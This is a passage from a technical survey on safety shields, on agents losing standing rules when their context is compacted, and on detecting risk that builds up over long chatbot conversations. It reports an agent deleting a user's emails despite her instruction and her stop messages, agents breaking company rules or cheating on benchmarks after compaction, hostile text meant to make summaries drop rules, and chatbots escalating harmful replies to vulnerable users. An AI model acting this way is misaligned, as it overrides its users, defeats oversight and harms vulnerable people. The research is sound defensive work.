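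Dividing a model is risky when harm is delayed, because the cause may lie in one part and the harm in another. This method checks each part as if the run ended just over its border, so an action can pass every check and still take the agent into a neighbouring part where no action is safe. The safety theorem still holds because it covers only permitted actions, but once the agent has none left, the pressure in a tank, for example, keeps rising. Sheng and colleagues also divide a model, in their case into rooms, but they count an exit as a goal only if the agent can stay safe in the next room. A plant with delayed hazards needs a similar check.

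### When a parameter of the plant is hidden

Friction, mass or gravity may differ between runs in ways the agent cannot see. A designer could treat each possible value as part of the state and track which values remain possible, but ten values would make the model ten times larger. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the system's recent movements to estimate how it is behaving. The shield uses this estimate to predict the result of each candidate action, with a safety margin that grows when recent predictions have been poor. If no candidate passes, it takes the one with the best safety score.

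In tests on simulated robots with parameter values outside the training range, the method had fewer violations than most rival methods, even though the rivals received the true values. The rivals that matched its safety earned less reward. The method's extra computation lengthened episodes by 5% to 45%.

This shield gives a much weaker guarantee than one computed from a complete model. If a safe action always exists, it limits the average rate of violations to 2% of steps with the setting used in the experiments. That would allow an average of 13 violations in a 650-step run. The shield also predicts only one or two steps ahead, because errors build up in longer predictions. In the original tank example, it would first react at step 648, long after the point of no return at step 600.

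### Hazards that the model leaves out

The main objection to shields is that they can foresee only the hazards in their model. Carr and colleagues partly answer this by proving that a rough model is enough for a shield that only has to avoid harm, as long as the model includes every transition that can really happen, even if it also includes some that can't. The sentence introducing this theorem in their paper states the condition backwards, so a designer should follow the formal definition.

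The shield no longer guarantees safety if the model omits even one real transition. In the two-valve example, if the designer forgets that valve A can jam, the set of possible states after step 12 contains only shut–shut, so the shield permits the pump and the tank may burst. Adding transitions to be safe can make the shield too restrictive. If the model lets any action lead to any state, it includes every real transition, but its shield would block every action.

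Extra transitions also weaken the guarantee about goals. The model might contain a route to the goal that doesn't exist in the real system, so the proof for shields with goals requires exactly the right transitions. Both proofs also assume a correct model of the sensor. If the sensor on valve A sticks at "shut" while the valve is open, and the model doesn't include this fault, the update will remove the true state. Sometimes no state will be left, and the operator at least knows that the model is wrong, but often a plausible set of wrong states will remain.

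The answer therefore works when the designer knows a hazard's mechanism but is uncertain of its probability, and it does not help if nobody has thought of the mechanism.

### When too many states remain possible

Junges and colleagues prove that any subset of a winning set is also winning. Adding a possible state can therefore remove permitted actions but never add any, so an agent that is unsure which of many states it is in may have few permitted actions. Suppose valve A can also slip open by itself at any time. A reading of "shut" may then be wrong one step later, so the shield never permits the pump.

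Noisy sensors cause a similar problem. If a gauge's errors follow a normal distribution, every reading is possible at every pressure, so no reading rules out a state. The designer could treat errors of more than five standard deviations as impossible, an assumption that would fail about once in 1.7 million readings. But a set of possible states still can't combine weak evidence from many readings. If the pressure would rise by a hundredth of the noise per step with the valve ajar, it typically takes about 290 steps to rule out that the valve is ajar when it is shut. The fitted line described earlier needed about 103 readings to detect the same drift.

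The agent can sometimes solve the problem by gathering information, for example by reading valve A. In the evasion task that Carr and colleagues used, the agent could scan the whole grid instead of moving. It scanned when its set of possible states grew so large that the shield blocked two directions.

Another option is to use probabilities again and limit or penalise the probability of a dangerous state directly, as *Particle Belief Representations for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) notes. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) concerns shields for models that give probabilities as ranges. Allowing a small risk does not make the general problem easier, though. Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger note that finding the best achievable probability of staying safe over an unlimited run is undecidable, which means no algorithm can do it for every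 model.

*PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) limits expected harm instead. In its example, the permitted average harm is 0.5, and the best policy takes a harmful action half the time. An ordinary shield would never allow that action. The PROSH shield learns to estimate future harm, gives the agent a risk budget, and switches to the safest known action often enough to stay within it. It needs no model, but its guarantee depends on the accuracy of the estimates and covers only average harm, which can be low even if disasters occasionally occur.

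If the designer can bound the probability of an unlikely event, a simpler compromise is to leave that event out of the model and add up the risk. Suppose 40 valves can each slip open with a probability of at most one in a billion per step. Over 650 steps, the chance that any of them slips is at most 40 × 650 / 1,000,000,000, or about one in 38,000. A shield that ignores slipping lets the agent use the pump, and if the rest of the model is correct, the risk of a burst is no higher than that.

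## Keeping rules and warnings when a language-model agent's context is shortened

In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, asked an AI agent to suggest which emails in her inbox to archive or delete. The agent ran on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant. In posts that Willison (2026) reproduced, she says she told it "don't action until I tell you to". It started deleting emails anyway and kept going after she sent three messages telling it to stop, so she had to run to her computer to stop it.

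The same instruction had worked on a small test inbox. Yue said her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, which "lost my original instruction". The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* records this as her own account of the cause. Another user suggested that the agent had other instructions telling it to be proactive. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that Yue replied she had deleted all such instructions she could find but might have missed some. The loss of her first instruction also doesn't explain why the agent ignored the later ones.

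Yue's instruction was a *standing rule*, one that should hold for the rest of a session. A shield can keep such a rule in a separate program that the agent cannot change, but a language-model agent usually keeps it in its context, along with everything else it has read.

### How compaction works

A typical harness, the software around the model, compacts the context as follows:

1. After each turn, it counts the tokens in the context and compares the total with a threshold.
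2. When the total reaches the threshold, it adds an instruction asking for a summary of the work so far.
3. The model, usually the same one that is doing the task, writes the summary.
4. The harness discards the old text. It starts a new context containing the system prompt (the developer's fixed instructions), the summary and sometimes the last few turns.
5. The agent continues from there.

The threshold is usually 90–95% of the context window, according to Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*.

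After compaction, an early message can affect the agent only through the summary. In *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), summaries of 100,000-token histories were on average 182 times shorter than the histories, and their length hardly depended on the length of the history. The next compaction summarises a context that begins with the previous summary, so a rule missing from that summary stays lost unless someone repeats it.

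Where a rule is stored strongly affects whether an agent still follows it after its context is compacted. Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, gave agents the same company rule in four places and then compacted the context. When the rule was in a system message that the harness preserved, violations did not increase. They rose by 50 percentage points when it was in a user's message, 45 in a memory entry and 33 in a tool's output. Yue's rule was in a user's message, where Chen found the largest increase.

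### What happens when the rule is missing

Wang and colleagues recreated the inbox task using gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, and the summary instructions that OpenClaw uses. They told the agent to suggest deletions without deleting anything, and the harness compacted its context at 100,000 tokens. They then sent messages such as "continue", which did not authorise any deletion. The agent never deleted an email before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but it deleted at least one afterwards in 30 of them.

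The summary kept the rule in 25 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 2 of them (8%). In the other 75 sessions, the summary omitted the rule, and the agent deleted emails in 28 of them (37%). When the researchers repeated the rule right after the summary, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions. The omission therefore accounts for many of the deletions but not all of them.

Chen tested seven models on nine rules. Each run gave the agent a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, followed by many harmless turns and then a request for something the rule forbade. A program checked whether the agent's final action broke the rule.

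With the full history in view, no model broke a rule. After one compaction, the models broke rules in 30% of runs, with rates from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. Without any rule, the models took the otherwise forbidden action in 47% of runs, so an agent might refuse many of the requests or handle them differently even without a rule.

Chen also found that agents broke the rule in 0% of the runs where the summary kept it and 38% of the runs where the summary omitted it. The comparison covers five models and includes some runs in which hostile text in the context was meant to make the summary omit the rule. When three language-model judges rechecked 81 compacted runs, the figures were 0% and 40%.

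Chen tested the cause by giving GLM-5.1 a summary that omitted the rule. The model broke the rule in 60% of runs, but in none when Chen put the rule back into the same summary. Nothing else had changed, so the omission must have caused the violations. The same edit can show whether an agent missed a hazard because its summary left out the warning sign. GLM-5.1 also never broke the rule when it read an uncompacted history of 5,900 tokens, which suggests that length was not the problem, although current agents often work with far longer histories.

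Chen then had one model write the summary and another act on it. The table shows how often the acting agent broke a company rule, with 15 runs for each combination.

| Model that wrote the summary | DeepSeek as agent | GLM as agent | Claude as agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

GLM-5.1 broke the rules in about half of the runs when it worked from another model's summary, although it had earlier seemed immune to compaction. Chen concludes that the summarizer causes the failure, not the agent. The summarizer has the larger effect in the table, but the agent matters too. With DeepSeek's summaries, the Claude agent broke rules about a third as often as the DeepSeek agent.

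### Which rules are most at risk

Five of Chen's nine rules were company policies, such as a spending limit of $100 or a requirement to write emails in English. The other four were general safety norms, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number. Compaction raised violations of the company policies by 50 percentage points but violations of the safety norms by only 6.

This is probably because a model's weights hold general norms, while a company policy exists only in the context. In the tank example, a model may have learned in training that it should not disable a pressure-relief valve, but it couldn't have learned there that this plant's operators want to approve every use of the bypass valve. A developer who tests an agent only on widely shared norms could therefore miss the problem.

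The wording and position of a rule also affect whether it survives, though good wording doesn't guarantee that it will. Wang and colleagues inserted 15 different rules into long histories of tool use and had gpt-oss-120b summarise them with OpenClaw's instructions. The model kept 36% of rules placed at the beginning, 57% of those in the middle and 80% of those at the end. Marking a rule as important raised its chance of survival from 24% to 38%, but made almost no difference if the rule already said that it applied for the rest of the session. Repeating a rule also helped, but repetitions beyond about 30 added little.

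### Why task scores barely change

Salle and colleagues found that agents often still do their work reasonably well after compaction, even though it loses so much. They varied the threshold for compaction between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens and measured performance on long tasks from PaperBench, where an agent reproduces the results of a machine-learning paper, and ProgramBench, where it rebuilds a program from its documentation and a copy that it can run but not read.

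GPT-5.4 went through about 15 compactions per run at the lowest threshold and 2 at the highest. Its scores hardly changed, and neither did those of Claude Opus 4.6, which also has a context window of a million tokens. The threshold had more effect on GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a 400,000-token window, which scored 0.38 on PaperBench at the lowest threshold and about 0.60 at thresholds of 260,000 tokens or more. On a third benchmark, scores varied too much between runs to show whether the threshold mattered.

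*CliffCompaction* (2026) found similarly small effects with another compaction method. The model Kimi K2.6 solved 73.9% of a set of programming problems with its full context and 73.3% when the harness compacted its context at 32,000 tokens.

But Salle and colleagues also checked whether the summaries kept ProgramBench's three rules against cheating: do not copy the original program, do not use the internet, and write an original implementation. The rules appear once, in the first message. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth omitted 1.93, and the thirtieth omitted 2.65, although the summary instructions explicitly called for constraints that should persist.

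GPT-5.3-Codex dropped an average of 2.73 of the three rules across all its summaries, compared with 1.76 for GPT-5.4 and 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6. Salle and colleagues suggest that newer models may write better summaries, but they could not separate this from the effect of training with longer contexts.

A summary can drop rules without lowering the agent's task score, partly because the agent's work is saved in files. If the summary omits what the agent has built so far, the agent can check the files, but no file records that it must stay off the internet. In addition, the score is based on passed tests, and breaking a rule does not make a test fail. Downloading the original source code could even help the program pass.

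Evidence from real sessions supports this explanation. Salle and colleagues studied 44 sessions in which people worked with coding agents and extracted 269 instructions that were still in force when compaction occurred. The summaries kept 81% of them. They lost only 6% of descriptions of features to build, but 36% of instructions about how to work and 37% of instructions about what to leave alone.

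In the ProgramBench runs with cheating, the cheating began before the first compaction, so these results do not show that losing the rules made agents cheat. Salle and colleagues point out that an agent already breaking a rule may have little incentive to repeat it in a summary, so cheating could cause the rule to be lost. The evidence that losing rules leads to violations comes from experiments by Chen and by Wang and colleagues, which controlled whether the agent could see the rule.

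### How many rules survive

Zerhoudi, Mitrović and Granitzer (2026), in *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory*, tested the instruction files that software projects write for their coding agents. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to shorten 20 sets of these files by half while keeping every safety rule word for word, and it kept 53% of the rules. Estimates vary widely between studies.

| Study | What the model summarised | Rules left after one summary |
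|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Histories of 100,000 tokens or more, with an added rule | 17% |
| Chen | Simulated office work, with a tight word limit | 22% |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | Instruction files, shortened by half | 53% |
| Salle and colleagues | ProgramBench runs | 69% |
| Salle and colleagues | Real coding sessions | 81% |

The lower figures partly reflect harsher conditions. When Chen cut the summary limit from 300 words to 15, the share of rules that survived fell from 88% to 23%. Wang and colleagues mostly tested smaller models, and two of their methods did not use a language model to summarize. They also built their chat histories by joining about 128 separate conversations, so a summarizer might reasonably have treated an early rule as part of a finished conversation. But joining conversations can't explain all of the loss, because in a separate test on 126 rules that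 occurred naturally in programming tasks, no method kept more than 29%.

Even if most rules survive each round of context shortening, too few may remain by the end of a long task. In Zerhoudi and colleagues' test, 53% of the rules survived the first round and only 10% were left after five. About 4% would have remained if every round had independently kept 53%, so the later rounds were somewhat less damaging than the first. Chen found that violations rose from 0% to 78% over four rounds.

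Compacting earlier does not necessarily preserve more rules. Wang and colleagues found that summaries of 10,000-token histories kept up to about 90% of rules in the tool-use setting, far more than summaries of 100,000 tokens. But an agent that compacts every 10,000 tokens needs about ten rounds to get through 100,000. If a rule has a 90% chance of surviving each round, it has about a 35% chance of surviving all ten. That is close to the 36% of rules that the best open-weight summarizer in this setting kept when summarizing 100,000 tokens at once.

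### Whether a longer context window solves the problem

A large enough context window removes the need to compact, and many tasks already fit in one. In the experiments of Salle and colleagues, the two models with million-token windows compacted only 0.7 and 2 times per run, even with the threshold set at 380,000 tokens, well below half their capacity. But an assistant that works for weeks will eventually fill any window, and long contexts take more compute to process.

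A rule can also lose influence while it is still in the context window. Wang and colleagues gave gpt-oss-120b whole histories of 100,000 tokens and asked it to choose between two responses, only one of which followed a rule stated at the start. It chose the response that followed the rule in 59–71% of cases, depending on the type of history, compared with 46–51% when no rule was given. When the rule came directly after a summary, it chose that response in at least 93% of cases.

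For two smaller models, a rule at the start of a long history of tool use made almost no difference. Qwen3-30B-A3B acted as the rule required in 46% of cases with the rule and 44% without it, and Gemma-4-E4B in 39% and 38%. Both followed the rule more than 99% of the time when it came directly after a summary. These models can handle only about 140,000 tokens, so a 100,000-token history is close to their limit. A model with a million-token window might do better at the same length.

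The results also depend on the task. In the inbox experiment, gpt-oss-120b obeyed the rule in every session until its context was compacted at 100,000 tokens. It had been working on a single task since receiving the rule, whereas in the other test the question could have little to do with the history.

Long contexts may weaken learned safety behaviour as well as instructions. Chen cites *When Refusals Fail* by Hadeliya and colleagues (2025), who found that agents' refusals became unstable in long contexts, so keeping the full text may not guarantee safe behaviour. Chen also cites Gamage (2026), who found that rules about what not to do lose their effect as a conversation grows, while rules about what to do persist.

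A longer context window postpones compaction and so reduces the number of times a rule can disappear, but it does not ensure that the rule still affects the agent when it matters. Repeating the rule near the end of the context addresses both problems.

### Keeping rules out of the summary

Chen proposes *pinning* rules. The harness stores each rule separately, inserts it word for word after every compaction and checks that it is there. With pinning, none of the seven models broke a rule after compaction. The pinned rule took up about 47 tokens, less than half a percent of a 10,000-token history.

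Pinning did not make the agents overcautious. When the request was allowed, agents with a pinned rule completed it in 99% of runs, compared with 90% for agents that had the rule in their full history. Pinning also worked when the harness stored 15 irrelevant rules alongside the relevant one.

If the developer knows the rules in advance, putting them in the system prompt is simpler and worked equally well in Chen's tests, provided the harness preserves the prompt. This doesn't help with rules that users add during a session, because the harness has to detect those before it can preserve them.

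Wang and colleagues tried the obvious approach of instructing the summarizer to preserve every rule that should continue to apply. On the long chat histories, this raised the share of rules that survived from 1% to 25% for one model and from 3% to 38% for another.

Using a separate program was much more effective. A small language model checks each user message for standing rules and adds any new ones to a list, which the harness attaches to every summary. On the same chat histories, the list contained 90% of the rules. Across all three types of history, agents followed the rules in 93–96% of cases with the list and about 54% without it. The small model probably does better because it searches one message at a time rather than 100,000 tokens.

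A separate list also has to stay up to date. For example, "Don't act until I tell you to" should stop applying once the user gives permission. The procedure that Wang and colleagues describe adds new rules and skips duplicates but has no step for removing expired rules, so the agent could keep refusing work that the user has approved.

Zerhoudi and colleagues use a language model to sort all of an agent's stored information into five types: safety rules, procedures, facts, preferences and past events. The harness keeps rules and procedures word for word, shortens facts and preferences, and reduces past events to a placeholder. When it cut the instruction files by half, it kept every item the model had labelled a safety rule. After five rounds of shortening, 96% of those items remained.

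This comparison favours their method, because the harness keeps whatever the classifier labels as a rule and the test counts only items with that label. They therefore also tested agents' behaviour in 200 medical scenarios, where an agent had to use shortened drug warnings to decide whether a treatment was safe. It chose correctly in 97% of cases with their method and 92.5% with Claude's ordinary summaries. Keeping only the first part of the text did about as well as their method, at 98%.

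Their harness also flags the result as unsafe if the rules and procedures alone exceed the space available, instead of leaving some out without warning. An operator can then allow more space or divide the task.

### Saving the history to a file

The harness can also save everything instead of choosing what to keep. Salle and colleagues tested this by writing the full history to a file before each compaction and giving the file's location in the summary. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored about the same on PaperBench as they did with ordinary summaries, but GPT-5.3-Codex's score fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. The experiment measured task scores, so it doesn't show whether agents used the file to recover lost rules.

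An agent may not look up a rule that has been dropped from its context. When it needs a missing detail, such as a function's name, it knows to search for it, but it has no reason to search for a rule it doesn't know it has lost. This is also true if the rule is saved as a note in a memory directory. A file is therefore reliable for storing rules only if the harness loads it automatically, which amounts to pinning the rules in context.

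A saved history is more useful for checking summaries. A second program could compare each new summary with the history and report any missing rules before the agent continues. Because the program would read the history every time, the check would not depend on the agent detecting that a rule was missing.

### Training an agent to write better summaries

An agent can also learn what to put in its summaries. *CompactionRL* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) includes compaction in reinforcement learning. During each training run, the model works on a programming task until its context is nearly full. It then writes a summary and continues from the system prompt, that summary and its last two steps. The harness does not keep the user's original message separately. At the end, a single reward for the task trains both the agent's actions and its summaries.

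This creates a problem of credit assignment. Compaction divides a run into segments, and training processes each one on its own. If every segment simply ended with the final reward, a summary from early in the run would seem to come just before success or failure. Li and colleagues therefore multiply the credit for each segment by

(γλ)^N

where N is the number of trained tokens in all later segments, γ is the discount factor and λ is the mixture setting of generalized advantage estimation. An early summary then receives less credit for a distant outcome. Without this correction, the success rate on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, fell from 66.4% to 63.0%.

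Before this training, the same model solved 59.8% of the problems when it used compaction. Training only its actions, not its summaries, raised this to 64.5%. Training both worked best, and also did better than training without compaction in a window twice as large, which reached 64.0% when tested in that window. The summaries became longer and more detailed as training went on. Li and colleagues have used the method in training GLM-5.2, a much larger open model.

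These results concern finished tasks, not rules or warnings. Training summaries on task reward probably does little to preserve warnings that rarely matter, though this is an inference from the training method and not a finding of Li and colleagues. Suppose losing a warning turns a success worth 1 into a failure worth 0 in one run in 1,000. Keeping the warning then adds 0.001 to the average reward. If the summary has room for either the warning or a detail that prevents failure in one run in 500, training will favour the detail.

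The incentive is weaker still if the harm doesn't affect the reward, as when the tank agent's job ends before the burst. If a rule makes the task harder, as ProgramBench's ban on internet access does, task reward could even favour summaries that omit the rule.

A developer could change the incentive by adding a penalty for harm and making dangerous situations more common in training than in use. Even then, the model would learn to keep only the kinds of warnings that came up in training when it writes a summary. Pinning is a more direct solution for rules that the developer or user can state.

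### Warnings that nobody stated as rules

An agent can forget a hazard even if its harness preserves every rule. When the tank agent leaves the bypass valve slightly open at step 10, the log records the event, but nobody tells the agent to remember it. Wang and colleagues' extractor looks for rules only in the user's messages, so it would miss this entry. Zerhoudi and colleagues' system would probably classify it as a past event, the type of information it discards most readily.

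Warnings are often statements of fact. "The patient is allergic to penicillin" contains no instruction, but an agent that forgets it may recommend a dangerous drug. About half of the safety sentences that Zerhoudi and colleagues took from US drug labels were plain statements, and fewer than a quarter were commands. When they rewrote 50 safety rules as plain statements, an ordinary language-model classifier recognised only 62% of them, and a search for words such as "never" found none.

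They improved on this by asking a different question about each item: could an action become unsafe if the agent didn't have this information? In symbols, the *safety margin* of item i is

margin(i) = maxₐ [P(unsafe | a, K without i) − P(unsafe | a, K)]

where K is everything the agent has stored and a is any action it might take. A language model estimates this margin, and the harness protects any item that scores above 0.5. With this test, the classifier recognised 90% of the plain statements.

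The test could protect the entry about the valve, but only if the model applying it knows what an open valve can lead to. The system also classifies each item only once, when the item is first stored. An open valve might be harmless at step 10 and become dangerous when a pump starts at step 500. Zerhoudi and colleagues acknowledge that items whose importance depends on the session would need a classifier that runs during the session.

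Judging items one at a time fails even in principle for a slow-building hazard. Roughly 100 gauge readings together reveal the tank's drift, but removing any one of them makes almost no difference, so each has a margin close to zero. If the harness therefore discards them all, the agent can no longer detect the drift unless the harness has stored a baseline or a running slope.

A summary can also turn a warning into reassurance. *Compaction as Epistemic Failure* (2026) documents cases in which Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, recorded partial output from timed-out commands as confirmed results. Later sessions inherited these results without rechecking them. The equivalent in the plant would be a summary listing the valve as shut although the command to shut it never finished.

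For these hazards, checking the environment directly is safer than relying on the summary. After each compaction, the harness could read the position of every valve and add the results to the new context. The agent would then learn that the bypass valve was open even if no record of step 10 remained. A chatbot often has nothing comparable to measure again, so it may need a separate safety summary to preserve earlier warning signs.

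## Noticing danger that builds up over a long conversation or task

A harness can preserve a rule that someone stated, but some dangers aren't covered by a stated rule and don't show up in any single message or action. Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he is sleeping three hours a night. A week later he mentions that he has stopped his medication, and then he asks for help with a large loan. Each message could be harmless on its own, but together they may be signs of a manic episode. To notice this, the chatbot has to remember the earlier messages and combine them, much as the tank agent has to combine many gauge readings to detect a slow drift.

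### How risk rose in simulated conversations

In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested nine chatbots on conversations of this kind, using a language model to play the users. Each simulated user had one of five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive–compulsive disorder or insecure attachment) and one of six aims, such as having a belief confirmed or getting help with a risky plan. Each of the 30 resulting profiles talked to each chatbot three times, for a total of 810 conversations of up to ten turns, where a turn is one message and one reply. Another language model scored every reply from 1 (no concern) to 10 (clearly harmful).

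The scores rose as the conversations went on, most steeply for simulated users with mania or psychosis. When the researchers grouped the conversations by the shape of this rise, they found four types:

- In low-risk conversations, the scores hardly rose.
- In gradual escalation, they climbed from turn to turn.
- In early escalation, they jumped after the first turn and stayed high.
- In recovery, they rose and then fell.

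The researchers' explanation is that replies that support most people can reinforce a particular person's illness. Agreeing that a coincidence seems meaningful is usually harmless, but it can strengthen a delusion in someone prone to psychosis. If the chatbot agrees a little more each time, a filter that checks replies one at a time may not block any of them.

Forgetting is an unlikely cause, because ten turns fit easily into these chatbots' context windows. The signs were still in context but did not make the replies cautious enough.

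The simulated users may also have caused part of the rise, since they were instructed to provoke a failure and could push harder at every turn. Two experiments help separate these influences, both starting from the first reply in a conversation to score at least 7. In one, the researchers replaced the user's preceding message with a calmer version, and the chatbot's new reply was much less concerning, so the chatbots were reacting strongly to the latest message. In the other, the researchers replaced the concerning reply with a safer one and let the conversation continue. Over the next five turns, the chatbot's replies scored about 0.4 points lower than in an unchanged copy of the conversation, and the difference showed no clear sign of fading. An early mistake therefore affects later replies, but correcting one reply removed only a small part of the risk.

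The chatbots' scores differed widely. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 1.02, close to the minimum, GPT-5 came next at 3.02, and Grok 4 scored worst. Newer versions were generally safer than older ones from the same company, except for Grok. The companies have since replaced all nine models.

To check the scoring, 27 clinicians rated a sample of replies. Their ratings correlated at 0.49 with the model's scores and at only 0.41 with each other. The automatic scores are therefore about as reliable as one clinician's opinion, but clinicians often disagree about a single reply. Weilnhammer and colleagues describe their results as a lower bound on the real risk, because 30 profiles cannot cover every kind of patient. However, the instructions to provoke failures tend to raise the measured risk, so the scores do not measure how often ordinary conversations go wrong.

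### Adding up mild signals

A simple way to notice gradual danger is to keep a running score. After each message, a classifier rates the message's risk as x, and the system updates the score R:

R_t = λ × R_{t−1} + x_t

As in the memory trace described earlier, λ is a forgetting factor between 0 and 1. Suppose the alarm threshold is 1, λ is 0.9, and the user's messages contain five mild signs that score 0.25 each, too low to trigger the alarm alone. The table shows the running score when the signs appear in consecutive messages and when they appear in every fifth message, with the messages in between scoring zero.

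| Sign | Score, consecutive messages | Score, every fifth message |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| 4 | 0.86 | 0.54 |
| 5 | 1.02 | 0.57 |

The consecutive signs set off the alarm at the fifth message. The spaced signs never do, however many there are, because the score levels off at 0.61. If λ is raised to 0.99, the fifth spaced sign brings the score to 1.13 and sets off the alarm. But a higher λ also lets noise build up. If ordinary messages score 0.05 each, they set off the alarm at the 23rd message when λ is 0.99, whereas they never push the score above 0.5 when λ is 0.9. Engineers who monitor factory processes deal with this by subtracting a typical reading at each step. Here, that would mean subtracting the score of a typical message, so that ordinary talk adds nothing on average.

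Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, give an exact definition of the problem, which they call conversational risk accumulation. A conversation shows it if three conditions hold:

- The conversation as a whole breaks a safety policy.
- A filter that sees one turn at a time scores every turn below its threshold.
- A scorer that also uses the history goes above its own threshold at some point.

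The examples mostly concern users who split a forbidden request into innocent-looking questions, or who collect harmless facts about a person until they can identify them. Whether a conversation meets the definition depends on the filter, since a better one might catch a turn that a weaker one lets through.

They built a running score from three signals. The first measures how far the topic has moved from where the conversation started, and the second measures whether the chatbot's refusals are becoming rarer. The third tracks the fraction of each person's or organisation's details that the chatbot has revealed, and squares it because a nearly complete profile is much more dangerous than a few scattered details. If the system lists six attributes for a person, such as employer and daily schedule, revealing two of them counts as 0.11 and revealing all six counts as 1.

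A simple weighted sum of the three signals worked poorly. Mishra and colleagues measured its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful conversation scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5, and the weighted sum reached about 0.60. Tuning the weights on a larger set of conversations raised this to 0.78, but only by putting 95% of the weight on the refusal signal.

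A small recurrent network did much better. It read the three signals at each turn, along with a few others such as reply length, and learned how they interact. After training only on synthetic conversations, it scored 0.919 on 972 conversations from collections of human-written chats. However, Qwen3Guard, a safety model that reads the whole transcript, scored 0.997 on the same conversations. Each had only three user messages, so the history hardly needed compressing. A running score should be more useful when a transcript is too long to reread at every turn.

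The harmful and harmless chats in this test also came from different collections, so a scorer could do well partly by recognising each collection's style. Mishra and colleagues found an even simpler shortcut in CoSafe, an existing set of test conversations. Every gradually harmful conversation in it had three user messages and every comparison conversation had one, so a program could get a perfect score just by counting messages. They therefore made all the conversations in their own test set the same length. Anyone testing a detector for slow-building danger needs to control for length in a similar way, because long conversations tend to differ from short ones in many ways unrelated to harm.

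### Forecasting when a conversation will become unsafe

Lin, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Trajectory-Level Safety Risks in Black-Box Multi-Turn Interactions*, trained a system called RECAST to predict when a conversation will become unsafe, whereas a running score measures the danger so far. After each turn, RECAST estimates the probability that the conversation will become unsafe in exactly one, two or three turns, or later or not at all. It warns when the combined probability for the next three turns exceeds a threshold. Its estimates draw on the recent turns and on a set of learned memory slots that hold information from further back.

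RECAST warned of 88.3% of failures, on average 2.41 turns ahead. The table shows how this changed with the information available, the length of the conversation and the threshold.

| Condition | Failures warned of | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 88.3% | 12.3% |
| Without long-term context | 80.8% | 18.3% |
| Without recent progression | 81.3% | 19.4% |
| Conversations of up to 3 turns | 79.4% | 5.3% |
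| Conversations of 8 turns or more | 93.2% | 19.3% |
| Warning threshold of 0.3 | 91.8% | 18.6% |
| Warning threshold of 0.7 | 85.7% | 9.8% |

Removing the long-term context made RECAST miss more failures and raise more false alarms, so the older turns helped it recognise harmless conversations as well as dangerous ones. But a longer conversation also gives the system more chances to raise a false alarm, for example when an agent repeats a drift test at every step.

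At the lowest threshold, warnings came an average of 3.32 turns before the failure. RECAST only predicts failures within the next three turns, so some of these warnings must have come before the failure was within that window. Like the early warnings from the robot critic that Ju and colleagues trained, they may partly reflect an estimate that the conversation is risky in general.

Earlier warnings did not clearly stop more attacks. When Lin and colleagues used RECAST to interrupt four kinds of automated attack on three language models, the success rate fell from 71.5% to 45.9%. Another defence, THRD, which judges the history without forecasting, lowered it to 45.7%. Adding Qwen3Guard to RECAST lowered it to 40.4%. RECAST's training data did not include two of the four kinds of attack.

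### Carrying warning signs from one conversation to the next

All these methods work within one conversation. If the man in the opening example starts a new chat for each message, a chatbot with no memory of earlier chats can't combine the warning signs. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a memory that carries such signs between chats. A model trained for safety reasoning writes *safety summaries*, short factual notes about earlier signs of danger. ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. They currently cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others, and OpenAI says it does not use them for general personalisation.

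OpenAI keeps the notes "only for a limited time" but does not say how long. Mental-health experts helped decide when the system should write a note, how much earlier context might matter, and how long ChatGPT should consider it.

The company also trained ChatGPT to make better use of context, and tested the changes on conversations designed to imitate high-risk situations.

| Type of danger | Improvement in safe responses within one long conversation | Improvement across conversations (GPT-5.5 Instant) |
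|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 50% | 39% |
| Harm to others | 16% | 52% |

These figures are hard to interpret because OpenAI gives no base rates. If "50%" means a relative increase, safe responses could have risen from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%. ChatGPT would still respond unsafely in 70% of tests in the first case and 10% in the second. For the same reason, the larger figure for harm to others across conversations doesn't show that ChatGPT handles those cases better. It may have started from a lower rate of safe responses, since without a summary it would have had no information from the earlier chat. OpenAI also doesn't report separate results for the summaries and the new training.

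Remembering signs of distress also has drawbacks, including false alarms. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 leads to serious harm, and a detector has the same error rates as RECAST. In 1,000 conversations, it would give about one correct warning and 123 false ones. OpenAI says dangerous cases are rare among hundreds of millions of interactions, so even a much more accurate detector would mostly flag people in no danger.

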